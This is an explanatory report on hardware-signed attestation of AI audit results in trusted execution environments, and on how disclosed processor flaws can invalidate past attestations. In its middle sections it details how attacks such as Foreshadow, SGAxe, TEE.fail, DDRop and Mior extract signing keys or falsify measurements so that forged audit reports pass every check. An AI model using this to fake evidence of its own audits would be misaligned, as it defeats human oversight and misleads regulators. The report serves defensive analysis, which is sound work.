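# What happens to past attested audit results when a flaw in trusted hardware is disclosed

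## What is an attested audit result?

An attested audit result is an audit finding signed by a computer processor. The signed statement identifies the program that produced the finding and the machine it ran on. People who never saw the audited data and do not trust the machine's owner can then check where the finding came from. The technique suits AI auditing because owners often will not hand over the material worth examining, such as model weights, test questions, or the private logs of an AI agent.

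All of this depends on the processor, and security researchers have more than once found ways to make processors of this kind sign false statements. Each discovery raises the question of how an auditor, a regulator or a court should treat results that the same kind of processor signed before anybody knew of the flaw. The answer depends on how the processor produces the signature and what the signature covers.

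### Trusted execution environments and measurements

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, which runs customers' virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. With a TEE, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have, and hardware checks detect tampering. Intel SGX protects a single process, which Intel calls an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

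Users of a TEE still have to trust someone. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the TEE's security guarantees to hold. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), users of AMD's version trust AMD's manufacturing, key handling and firmware, and they trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. The cloud provider usually both houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so users trust the provider not to attack the hardware even though they don't trust its hypervisor.

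A measurement is the cryptographic digest that identifies the program loaded in the TEE. A digest is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any byte changes. On SEV-SNP, a security processor goes through the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, hashing the previous digest together with each new page's contents, address and permissions. The final value therefore depends on every byte and on the order of loading. The measurement doesn't cover files the machine reads after it has started, and it doesn't show whether the program is good. Asad and colleagues point out that an image with a backdoor still gets a valid measurement, so a verifier has to know from elsewhere which measurements belong to good software.

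### How a report is made and checked

An attestation report is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program was loaded and on what platform. Intel calls it a quote. Producing a quote on TDX takes two stages, which Intel (2023) describes in its specification for the signing software.

In the first stage, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave generates an attestation key, the secret key the platform uses to sign reports. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with another key, which is unique to the processor and its patch level. Intel has issued a certificate for this second key, and that certificate can be traced back to Intel's root authority.

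To make the report in the second stage, the virtual machine requests from the hardware an unsigned record of its measurements and the platform's security versions. The quoting enclave confirms that the record came from the same physical machine, then signs it with the attestation key. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a TDX report depends on SGX as well as TDX.

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical specifications for the internet. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the verifier appraises that evidence. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and an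 auditor with the right software can easily be both verifier and relying party. A regulator might receive only the verifier's conclusion and never see the evidence behind it.

According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that offer TDX machines, anybody can verify a quote, and the verifying party decides what to check. Intel lists four checks among the possible ones:

- The signature leads through the certificates to an Intel root.
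- The components of the TCB are at an acceptable patch level, which the verifier reads from security version numbers.
- The measurements match the expected program.
- The report data, a field that the program inside the TEE fills in, holds the expected value.

For the first two the verifier needs certificates, revocation lists and version tables signed by Intel, together known as verification collateral.

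### Binding a finding to a report

The report data field links an attestation report to an audit. On TDX the field holds 64 bytes, and according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, it typically carries a nonce, a random number that proves the report is fresh. An audit program can instead use the field for a digest of the audit finding. The finding itself would not fit in 64 bytes, but the digest of a document of any length does, and the hardware signs the digest along with the rest of the report.

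Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, gives this a precise form. Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, wanted software vendors to be able to prove that their secret source code had passed an audit. The audit program runs in a TEE, examines the code and issues

```
R_Aud = AR_Aud( H(d_Aud) )
d_Aud = ( h_S, h_ConfBld, h_Aux, Conf_Aud, Verdict )
```

Here H is a hash function, and AR_Aud(x) is an attestation report of the audit program with x in its data field. The document d_Aud contains digests of the source code (h_S), the build settings (h_ConfBld) and any private extra input, such as a formal proof (h_Aux). It also contains the audit configuration and the verdict, both unhashed. The vendor publishes d_Aud and R_Aud. A verifier hashes d_Aud and checks the result against the report's signed data field, which will not match if the vendor has changed even one word of the verdict.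 The verifier also computes the audit program's expected measurement from its public release.

Imamura built a small prototype on Intel SGX. It takes a Python script, runs a syntax check and a security scanner called Bandit, writes the verdicts and the script's digest to a file, and puts that file's 48-byte digest in the quote. The prototype creates these certificates, but Imamura only describes the verifier's side and does not implement it.

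No hardware can stop a vendor from running many audits and publishing only the favourable ones. A clean verdict therefore shows only that one audit, under one configuration, gave that result, and other audits may have failed. Imamura advises relying parties to prescribe the audit configuration in advance instead of accepting whichever one the vendor chose. This helps a lot with source code, because the verifier can also check that the audited code is the code now running. A log file has no running counterpart to compare it with, so its owner could audit several edited versions and hand over only a clean report, unless someone independent has fixed the log's digest beforehand.

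The main reason to use hardware instead of purely mathematical methods for proving facts about hidden data is that it adds far less computation. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) puts the work of producing a zero-knowledge proof, the main mathematical alternative, at several orders of magnitude more than the computation itself, while recent TEEs add less than 10 percent. One of the paper's examples closely resembles an audit of private logs. The database stays hidden, and only its digest, a query and the query's answer are public.

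### A worked system for AI benchmarks

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a full system for testing AI models in this way. It is designed for cases where the developer will not release the model's weights and the auditor will not release the test questions, because the developer could use them to cheat.

In one protocol for attested audits, a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts from a public software image, generates a fresh key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key. The developer and the auditor each check that report, then encrypt their material with the public key and upload it. The TEE runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox and produces a single aggregate score. A second report binds the digests of the model, the audit code and the test data to that score, and is added to a transparency log, a public register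 of such reports.

Later, a member of the public can send prompts to the model inside another TEE. That TEE fetches the earlier audit report, stops if the loaded model's digest doesn't match the one in the report, and returns each answer with a new report linking the prompt, answer, model and score. In an optional earlier step, a developer can compress a model inside a TEE and prove which original the compressed version came from.

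The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon's hypervisor in a way that SGX and TDX do not. On 500 prompts from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of graphics processors fits the $2.61 setup, while the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Most of the expense comes from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect TEE-capable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

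An attested audit result depends on the hardware vendor. An audit can run separately on several vendors' trusted execution environments (TEEs), so that the parties can choose later which report to believe, but then a single broken TEE is enough to leak the model or the test questions.

### A running example

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent make payments but requires a human to approve each one. On 1 September 2025, an auditor's query runs over the agent's payment logs without the auditor seeing any of the payments. It runs inside an Intel TDX virtual machine on a 5th-generation Xeon server processor patched to the November 2024 level, and finds that no payment lacked human approval. The program hashes the log digest, the query text and the finding together, and the hardware signs an attestation report containing the resulting hash. A regulator, the relying party, reads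 the finding and files it.

The date comes from the auditor's records. As Birkholz and colleagues note, many TEEs have no clock of their own that they can trust.

For the finding to be true, five things must hold:

1. The query is honest. It must really look for unapproved payments, and do so correctly. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, make the general point that authenticating a program is not enough, since users also need evidence that the program deserves trust.
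2. The logs are complete. The report binds the finding to whatever files went in. If someone deleted the awkward payments on 31 August, the hardware will sign a true statement about a false log.
3. The processor executed the query correctly and nobody interfered. This includes plain accidents: Russinovich and colleagues observe that an undetected flipped bit, from overheating or a cosmic ray, can yield a false result with a valid signature, where a zero-knowledge proof would fail to verify.
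4. The attestation key stayed secret. Anyone who obtains it can sign a report for a query that never ran.
5. The vendor's certificate chain is sound, meaning that Intel certified only keys held in genuine processors and that nobody has stolen or misused the keys further up.

In *Understanding Attestation*, Guttman and Ramsdell arrived at a similar division through a formal analysis of SGX. They separate assumptions about the hardware, about how organisations create and certify keys, and about what the attested program does. None of these covers whether the input data are complete. Their method shows what follows if the assumptions are true, but offers no evidence that they are. In a footnote, they concede that a published attack had already falsified one of them for SGX, the assumption that the signing key is secret.

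An auditor can check for a dishonest query by reading the code, and for a doctored log by comparing it with bank statements. The rest of this report covers correct execution, the secrecy of the key and the certificate chain, because a flaw in the processor can affect them.

### Why such a result stays in use for years

Most attestation is short-lived. In one of the standard uses that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a laptop tries to join a company network, and the network equipment requires evidence that its software is in order. Only the laptop's current state matters, so the verifier sends a nonce and accepts only a report that contains it. Once the laptop is admitted, the report is no longer needed. If a hardware flaw is disclosed the next day, the company can patch the laptop and request a new report, though there may well be damage from the day before.

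The regulator in the example cannot replace the old report by asking for a new one, because the finding concerns payments already made and a fresh report from the same server in 2027 would describe the server as it is in 2027. The old report is easy to keep and pass on. Russinovich and colleagues measured a compressed SGX report at about 2,355 bytes, and a laptop verified it in 27 milliseconds. Imamura deliberately omits the nonce because a certificate records a completed computation and is meant to be reused with every later deployment of the same code. In the benchmark system, each new user's session uses an audit report made earlier, possibly much earlier. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

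Imamura states that this kind of reuse requires the TCB under which the hardware signed to still be trusted when somebody relies on the certificate.

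## How can a hardware flaw make an attestation false?

A flaw's effect on an old audit result depends on what it lets an attacker do. Some flaws only leak data. An attacker might read the payment logs in the example, but the finding about them stays true. Other flaws leak the key that signs attestation reports, and whoever has that key can write a report for an audit that never ran. Still others let an attacker corrupt a program while it runs, or corrupt the measurement that the hardware has recorded for it. The hardware then signs a false statement with a genuine key, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the key.

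One flaw can do several of these things. Some of the best-known attacks were first used to read memory in general. Researchers later used them to read a signing key, which made it possible to forge reports.

### Flaws that leak only data

Skyfall, an attack on AMD server processors, became public in November 2026. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own account, software with full control of a server can recover information that the processor has left in its cache, including the saved state of SEV-SNP virtual machines. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that they had changed the virtual machine's kernel to make this easier, though they say a real attacker could do it without the change.

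*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in the TDX module, the Intel firmware that manages TDX virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine on the same server could read the module's memory one bit at a time. The attestation key is held by the quoting enclave, not in that memory, so this leak alone does not let anyone forge a report.

A leak of this kind changes little about a finding the hardware has already signed, because the query still ran and its result still reflects the logs. The harm falls on the company whose payments someone may have read. Benchmarks are a partial exception. If secret test questions leak, a developer can train a model on them, which may inflate the model's later scores on those questions. Scores from before the leak still hold, but the date of the leak may be unknown.

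The effect of a leak also depends on whether the leaked data includes a key that something else relies on. Suppose the payment logs were stored on an encrypted disk in the weeks before the audit. A host with the disk key could have rewritten them, and the audit program would then have reported correctly on a false log, with a genuine signature and measurement.

### How a leak becomes a forgery

The most damaging secret to leak is the signing key. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. A verifier's other conclusions, such as that a certain program ran in a real TEE, depend on an assumption about who has that key. On Intel's systems, only the quoting enclave should have it, and the enclave checks where a record came from before signing. Someone who steals the key can skip that check and sign any measurement and report data on an ordinary laptop, and the signature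 will still verify.

The quoting enclave is itself an SGX enclave, so its signing key has the same memory protection as the secrets in customers' enclaves. A flaw that exposes those secrets may well expose the key too. The failure of confidentiality then becomes a failure of integrity, because anyone who has the key can sign false attestations.

The Foreshadow attack showed in August 2018 that a hardware flaw can expose the keys used to sign attestations. The attack exploits speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on instructions that it may later discard. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used traces of the discarded work to read the full memory of SGX enclaves, even where the enclave's own code had no bug. They extracted the attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave and used them to sign counterfeit quotes. A remote party accepted these as proof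 that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX under the researchers' control.

For privacy reasons, SGX attestation at the time hid which machine had signed a quote, so a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of them, as Van Bulck and colleagues point out. Foreshadow also exposed sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt data they store outside the TEE. An attacker with a sealing key can alter the stored data and reseal it without the owner noticing, which is another way to give an audit a false log.

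Intel patched Foreshadow and revoked the extracted keys, but in June 2020 a different leak exposed attestation keys again. In *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) described a speculative execution attack that lets the attacker choose what data to leak, and a version called SGAxe that targets SGX. With SGAxe they recovered the quoting enclave's sealing keys. They then used these to decrypt the attestation keys in the enclave's long-term storage (The Hacker News, 2020).

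The machine was fully updated, and Intel considered it trustworthy. Intel's attestation service accepted quotes that the researchers had forged. The researchers also set up a Twitter bot that signed a quote for anyone who asked, so people could pass SGX attestation without owning an SGX machine.

Even careful checking of patch levels in May 2020 would not have protected a relying party against SGAxe, because no patch existed yet. Careless checking increases the risk. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that attestation keys were extracted from an outdated machine that a Blu-ray player program still accepted.

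### TEE.fail

Foreshadow and SGAxe attacked the older design of SGX and did not affect TDX, which the payments audit used. TEE.fail, which became public on 28 October 2025, attacks TDX by monitoring the wires between the processor and its memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic. Their set-up cost under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They bought second-hand equipment, including outdated logic analysers, and assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Theirs was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory standard of current servers.

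The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption on server TEEs is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who has learned which value a ciphertext represents can recognise that value when it appears again. The values that Intel's software fetches from memory while making a signature depend on the private key, and the team recovered a key by observing a single signing operation.

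According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel adopted deterministic encryption to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. They call it a step back from the earlier SGX design for personal computers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two interposer attacks from 2025, to the deterministic scheme. According to the paper, the earlier design resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, and a fix requires changes to the encryption engine inside the processor.

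The researchers extracted the key that certifies attestation keys, which is one step higher in the chain than the keys from Foreshadow and SGAxe. SGX and TDX both depend on it. The researchers used it to certify their own attestation keys, with which they could sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. The extracted key came from a machine with the status UpToDate, which Intel's verification data assigns to fully patched platforms.

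A report forged in this way passes all four checks on Intel's list, so a verifier who does everything right will accept it. The signature leads through valid certificates to an Intel root. The patch level is the best available. The measurement is correct because the forger copied it from the audit program's public release, and the report data matches because the forger computed the digest of a finding he wrote himself.

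TEE.fail also affects audits that run on graphics processors. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors have their own TEE and attestation. TEE.fail did not extract NVIDIA's keys, but it forged the TDX evidence and then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own. It did this with dstack, software for running applications in TDX. Two applications, a notebook host and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A graphics processor's attestation doesn't help much if nobody can tell which computer the processor is in. This is a problem for attested AI benchmarks, because TEE-capable graphics processors are the main hope for making them affordable.

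The results on AMD were different, although The Hacker News (2025) and other outlets reported TEE.fail as an attack on both companies' products. On SEV-SNP, the team extracted signing keys belonging to the customer's software from a standard cryptographic library running inside a virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so TEE.fail does not let anybody forge an AMD report.

Whether an AMD-based audit result survives therefore depends on how the audit program was designed. If the program puts the digest of each finding into a fresh attestation report, as Imamura's does, someone who steals the program's own keys can't produce a false report. But a designer might instead attest a public key once and have the program sign all its later findings with the matching private key. TEE.fail could expose that private key, and an attacker could then use it to forge findings.

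### A stolen key that works for every version

AMD's attestation keys have also been vulnerable. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that software alone could extract the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed the system to limit the damage from such thefts. Each signing key depends on the version of the firmware, and the processor derives it from a chain of seeds. Slightly simplified, the chain is

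```
s(255) = root seed
s(i-1) = H( s(i) )
```

where H is a hash function and i is a security version number, which AMD raises when it fixes a flaw. Firmware at version 10 receives s(10) but nothing higher. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an attacker who breaks old firmware cannot compute the seed for version 11, and so cannot forge a report from patched firmware. The chain can be followed downwards, though, so s(10) yields the seeds of all earlier versions.

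Anyone who has the root seed can derive every seed in the chain. Shen and Qin's attack therefore makes it possible to forge reports for any firmware version, including versions the machine has never run. If someone has extracted a Milan processor's root seed, a high version number in a report is not evidence that the processor ran that version.

The attack starts from a firmware flaw that AMD acknowledged in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. More than four years later, Shen and Qin were the first to show publicly that it was exploitable. Anyone with similar skills could have done the same work privately in the meantime.

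### When genuine hardware signs a false statement

In *DDRop*, made public in September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forge a TDX report without stealing a key. They also use an interposer, but theirs drops chosen writes instead of reading the encrypted data, so the old contents stay where the new ones should be. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development.

The encryption doesn't catch this because the processor can decrypt what it reads but cannot tell whether it is the latest value written to that address. The researchers suppressed selected writes to give their own virtual machine access to any physical address in the server's memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes this as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data from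 it.

An attacker with DDRop can make an attestation false without stealing a key. When a virtual machine starts, the TDX module computes the launch measurement and stores it in a control structure in memory. When the virtual machine later requests a report, the module copies the measurement from there. The attacker starts a rogue virtual machine and replaces its stored measurement with that of a trusted program. The control structure is encrypted under the rogue machine's own key, so the attacker can write readable values into it.

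From then on, everything works as Intel designed it. The TDX module puts the measurement stored in memory into the record. The quoting enclave correctly confirms that the record came from this machine and signs it with the attestation key. Only the stored measurement is false, and none of these steps checks it.

TDX has an optional stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, which does not prevent this forgery but does prevent tampering with other people's virtual machines. The default mode allows such tampering. In that mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. The machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50% chance of success.

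Researchers had forged measurements on AMD's hardware before. Wilke's dissertation describes an attack that forged SEV-SNP reports by making two addresses lead to the same memory. SGX and TDX check for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM then got round such start-up checks by creating the duplicates while the machine was running. Keysight (2025) explains how Battering RAM's inventors captured the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it during the launch of a malicious one. Keysight also noted, correctly, that Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX, but eleven months later DDRop achieved a similar forgery on both.

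Mior, the most recent forgery of this type, needs no interposer. It came from a team at ETH Zurich and became public in the same week of November 2026 as Skyfall. It interferes with an AMD processor while SEV-SNP is starting up, so the table that protects virtual machines' memory is never completely filled in with the correct contents. *Mior* (2026) describes it as a software-only attack that can read and modify protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. In one test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the malicious machine's reports then described the harmless software.

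The team ran Mior on only one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think the previous two generations may also be vulnerable, but they had no suitable machines to test.

An attacker can also disturb the computation without changing the measurement. defuse.ca cites Plundervolt, a 2019 attack that used a software control for the processor's voltage and frequency to cause errors in SGX computations. Shen and Qin mention CacheWarp, which returns parts of an SEV-SNP virtual machine's state to earlier values. In these cases the right program ran, but it may have computed the wrong answer. Producing a false result that helps the attacker takes more control than causing a fault. A random error in the payments query would more likely crash it than make it report that no payment lacked approval. An attacker who can steer the program, or reset a counter of unapproved payments to zero at the right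 moment, would be much more dangerous.

Someone with a stolen key can sign as many false reports as they like, on any computer, long after they have returned the server to its rack. DDRop and Mior instead corrupt a measurement, so each false report has to come from the manipulated machine.

### Software access and physical access

The attacks on signed results differ a great deal in who could carry them out.

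| Attack | Public since | What the attacker gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | SGX memory and attestation keys | Software on the machine |
| SGAxe | June 2020 | SGX memory and attestation keys | Software on the machine |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel's certifying key for a platform; on AMD, secrets inside virtual machines | Physical access, equipment under $1,000, control of host software |
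| Shen and Qin's attack | May 2026 | Root seed of an AMD Milan processor | Control of host software and firmware |
| DDRop | September 2026 | False measurement on TDX; access to protected memory | Brief physical access, $159 in parts, control of host software |
| Mior | November 2026 | False measurement on SEV-SNP; access to protected memory | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card |

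A host's administrator can carry out the software attacks remotely. Shen and Qin note that an attacker can rewrite a server's firmware through its remote management controller. A TEE is supposed to keep administrators out, and the Mior team stresses that AMD's own threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted. An administrator who can attack one server through software can usually attack a thousand.

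These attacks are also hard to detect afterwards. Van Bulck and colleagues say that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker with full control could alter the logs anyway. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no malicious use of SGAxe, but thought it very unlikely that a victim could tell.

Physical attacks require someone to touch the machine, and Intel and AMD both consider them outside the protection their TEEs promise. How hard that is depends on the attack. TEE.fail used bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the attacker does everything else through software after that one visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre technicians, tampering during shipping, and legal compulsion as ways to get physical access.

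*TEE Anchor* argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better because the attacker has to install a device. This is true when the attacker wants secrets. To read a particular company's payment logs, for example, an attacker has to reach the server that holds them, and guards and cameras make this difficult.

Forging a report is easier than breaching an audit's privacy, because the forger can use any server of the right type. A forger can buy one, take it home, extract its key or fit an interposer, and produce a report that contains the measurement of any public audit program. Guards at the data centre where the audit supposedly took place would see none of this. The report can be traced to an individual processor, but this helps only if the relying party knows which processors are in guarded buildings. Without that knowledge, the need for physical access protects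 the privacy of an audit much better than the truth of its result. For this reason, some operators have begun to verify where machines are located.

A customer also has far more to gain than its cloud provider from making the customer's audit come out clean, and may well own servers.

### The payments audit

The audit in the running example ran on 1 September 2025, on a 5th-generation Xeon with TDX. The TEE.fail attack became public eight weeks later. Intel's notice about it, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues worked on the 5th generation. The weakness had been in the processor since manufacture. The researchers took their key from a fully updated machine, so newer patches would not have removed the weakness.

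The AMD attacks do not affect this result. The TDX module flaw may have exposed some of the module's memory to another virtual machine on the same server, but it gives no reason to doubt the finding.

The regulator's file could be false if somebody used TEE.fail to forge a report. If they used it only to read the payments, the company has suffered a breach, but the file is still correct. A company that ran the audit on its own server could, for under $1,000 and with considerable skill, have extracted that server's key, written the finding it wanted and signed a report for a query that never ran on the logs. If the audit ran at a cloud provider, the company could have done the same with a server bought for the purpose, unless the auditor had a record of which processor to expect.

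A year after the audit, DDRop gives the regulator a second reason to doubt the result. With DDRop, the company could have started a virtual machine that always reports a clean result, given it the measurement of the auditor's real query, and let the server sign the attestation. No public evidence shows that anyone had a device that could do this in September 2025. But people can know about a flaw well before it is published. The first Foreshadow team notified Intel on 3 January 2018, seven months before the public learned of the flaw.

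There is no evidence here that the company cheated. To do so, it would have needed the skill and the intent, and it would have had to either find the weakness before the researchers published it or persuade the auditor to accept a report made after publication. But a forged report would pass the same checks as an honest one, so the regulator cannot use those checks to tell them apart.

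## What do chip makers do after a flaw is disclosed?

After most flaws are disclosed, the chip maker releases a fix and changes the attestation keys, so that a patched machine can prove it has the fix. Intel calls this trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, and AMD has a similar process. It works well for flaws in firmware and in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that the manufacturer can update. But an update can't replace a secret burned into the chip at the factory or redesign the circuits that encrypt memory.

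### How Intel's recovery works

Each updatable component of the trusted computing base has a security version number (SVN), which Intel raises when it releases a security fix for that component. Attestation reports include these SVNs, but a number alone would prove little, because an attacker who controlled flawed microcode could make it report the SVN of the fixed version.

Intel ties keys to versions so that someone who has broken an old version can't sign as a newer one. Anati (2016) explained in *TEE*, a talk given for Intel, that the processor uses a one-way function to derive its keys from a secret root key and the current security version numbers (SVNs). Each new SVN produces new keys. A machine with old microcode has the same root key, but the hardware won't give software the keys for a version newer than the one it is running.

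Take the server from the payments audit, and suppose its owner installs a set of fixes. The recovery has six steps:

1. Intel writes the fix and raises the SVN of each component it changes. Server makers package many of these fixes in a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
2. The owner installs the update and restarts the machine if necessary.
3. The processor derives new keys from the new SVNs. One of them is the provisioning certification key, which certifies attestation keys. This is the key that TEE.fail extracted.
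4. Intel issues a certificate for the new certification key at its new patch level.
5. Intel publishes new signed version tables, which tell verifiers which SVNs include the fixes. Verifiers can request the new tables on the day of disclosure, but by default they get them 12 months later, a delay that Intel allows so that owners have time to update.
6. The quoting enclave generates a new attestation key, the certification key certifies it, and the machine produces a fresh quote. A verifier compares the SVNs in the quote with the tables and sees that the machine has the fixes.

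The third step may not apply to every fix. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the certification key as unique to a platform and its TCB, which it limits to the hardware and the enclave that uses the key. Because that TCB excludes the TDX module, updating only the module appears to change the version numbers in reports without giving the machine a new certification key. If so, the update would not lock out someone who had already stolen the key.

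Updated software can still obtain the older sealing keys for stored data. Anati explains that this lets owners carry their data over to the new version. However, a patched enclave that still accepts old data will also accept data that someone altered and resealed with a stolen key.

### Which fixes need a restart

A machine can have a fix installed and still not show it in attestation, as Intel (2021) explains in a white paper on SGX. An operating system can load new microcode at any time, but enclaves already in memory, and whatever created the keys they rely on, ran under the old microcode. SGX attestation therefore reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. The processor records the microcode's security version number (SVN) when software first uses SGX, and at one time only a restart could update that record.

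Some processors now have an instruction called EUPDATESVN that updates the record while the machine is running. It fails if any enclave remains in protected memory, so the operator has to shut down every enclave, run the instruction and then restart the enclaves. The instruction also generates new internal keys, so that nothing created under the old microcode stays in use.

This doesn't help with every fix, because some microcode updates only take full effect if the BIOS loads them. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the company's public record of recoveries, sorts fixes by what the operator has to do before attestation will show them:

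| What the fix changes | What the operator does | Restart needed |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode that the operating system can load, for SGX | Loads it, empties protected memory, runs EUPDATESVN | None if the operating system supports this, otherwise a warm restart |
| Microcode that the operating system can load, for TDX | Loads it | None if the hypervisor supports this, otherwise a warm restart |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Installs a new BIOS | Yes |
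| Authenticated code modules, signed code that comes with the BIOS | Installs a new BIOS | Cold restart, with the power off |
| TDX module | Installs a new module | None if the hypervisor supports this, otherwise a warm restart |
| Intel's own SGX enclaves | Updates and reloads the enclave | None |

A maintenance log and an attestation report can disagree even when neither has been falsified. If the operator loads new microcode in August but doesn't restart until October, SGX reports from September may still show the old security version number. An auditor should go by the report, since enclaves running in September may have started under the old microcode.

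### Five recoveries in two years

Intel numbers its recoveries with a counter. The five recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026, numbered 17 to 21, covered 24 security advisories. The table shows how many of those advisories affected the 5th-generation Xeon, the processor in the payments audit.

| Recovery | Public since | Advisories | Affecting 5th-generation Xeon | What that processor needed |
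|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | February 2024 | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| 18 | September and November 2024 | 7 | 5 | New BIOS with a cold restart, new TDX module |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 4 | 0 | Nothing |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 6 | 4 | New BIOS, new TDX module |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 2 | 2 | New TDX module |

The payments server had the November 2024 fixes, and recovery 19 did not affect it. Recovery 20, released twenty days before the audit, included fixes for the server's processor, so the server was out of date when it signed the finding on 1 September 2025. A twenty-day delay is ordinary for a server that needs a new BIOS and a planned restart.

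Recovery 21, released three and a half months after TEE.fail, was not a response to it. Its two advisories concern out-of-bounds reads and writes in the TDX module.

On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed an access-control flaw in Xeon 6 processors that could leak data protected by TDX. Intel employees had found the flaw, and the company said it was planning another recovery. Intel's TDX module advisory (2026), published the same day, covers further flaws in the module, which Intel rated high severity.

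Intel has also made mistakes in the recovery process. After recovery 19, its tables listed a BIOS update as necessary for some older machines that needed only microcode loaded by the operating system. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed the error to an oversight and announced a correction for 8 August, almost three months after the recovery began. Until then, verifiers who used the new tables rated some properly patched machines worse than they should have.

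From recovery 18 onwards, another error could cause Intel's verification library to omit advisories about the TDX module from the list given with each verdict. The verdict on the patch level was still correct. Intel released a fix in late 2025, but any advisory list an auditor filed with a TDX result before then may be incomplete.

Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel may also remove it from the table and stop evaluating whether new flaws affect it. An audit result that a court needs ten years later could well come from such a processor, and the absence of an advisory would then not show that the processor was unaffected.

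### AMD's versioned keys

AMD signs SEV-SNP reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on the chip and on its firmware versions. The hash chain described earlier produces this key. Shen and Qin worked out how AMD runs the chain through several layers of software. The processor's permanent start-up code is layer 0, followed by the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. For each step from layer l to layer l+1, the calculation is

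```
t(255)    = seed(l)
t(i-1)    = H( t(i) )
seed(l+1) = H( 0 || t(v) )
```

where seed(0) is the root seed, H is a hash function, v is the SVN of the software in layer l+1, and 0 || t(v) means t(v) with a block of zeros in front. The zeros keep the seeds that pass between layers separate from the values inside each chain. Because every layer adds its own SVN, raising the version of the bootloader, the firmware or the microcode changes the final key.

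Each layer also passes t(v-1) to the next one. With it, new firmware can compute the keys of older versions, which AMD allows on purpose so that a machine can go on signing at an earlier version for a while. According to Asad and colleagues, this gives AMD time after an update to make the new certificates available. For the same reason an SEV-SNP report has more than one TCB value:

- The current TCB is the set of versions running when the machine makes the report.
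- The reported TCB is the set of versions from which the machine derived the signing key. It can be older than the current TCB.
- The committed TCB is a minimum, and the machine refuses to go back to anything older.
- The launch TCB is the set of versions that was running when the virtual machine started.

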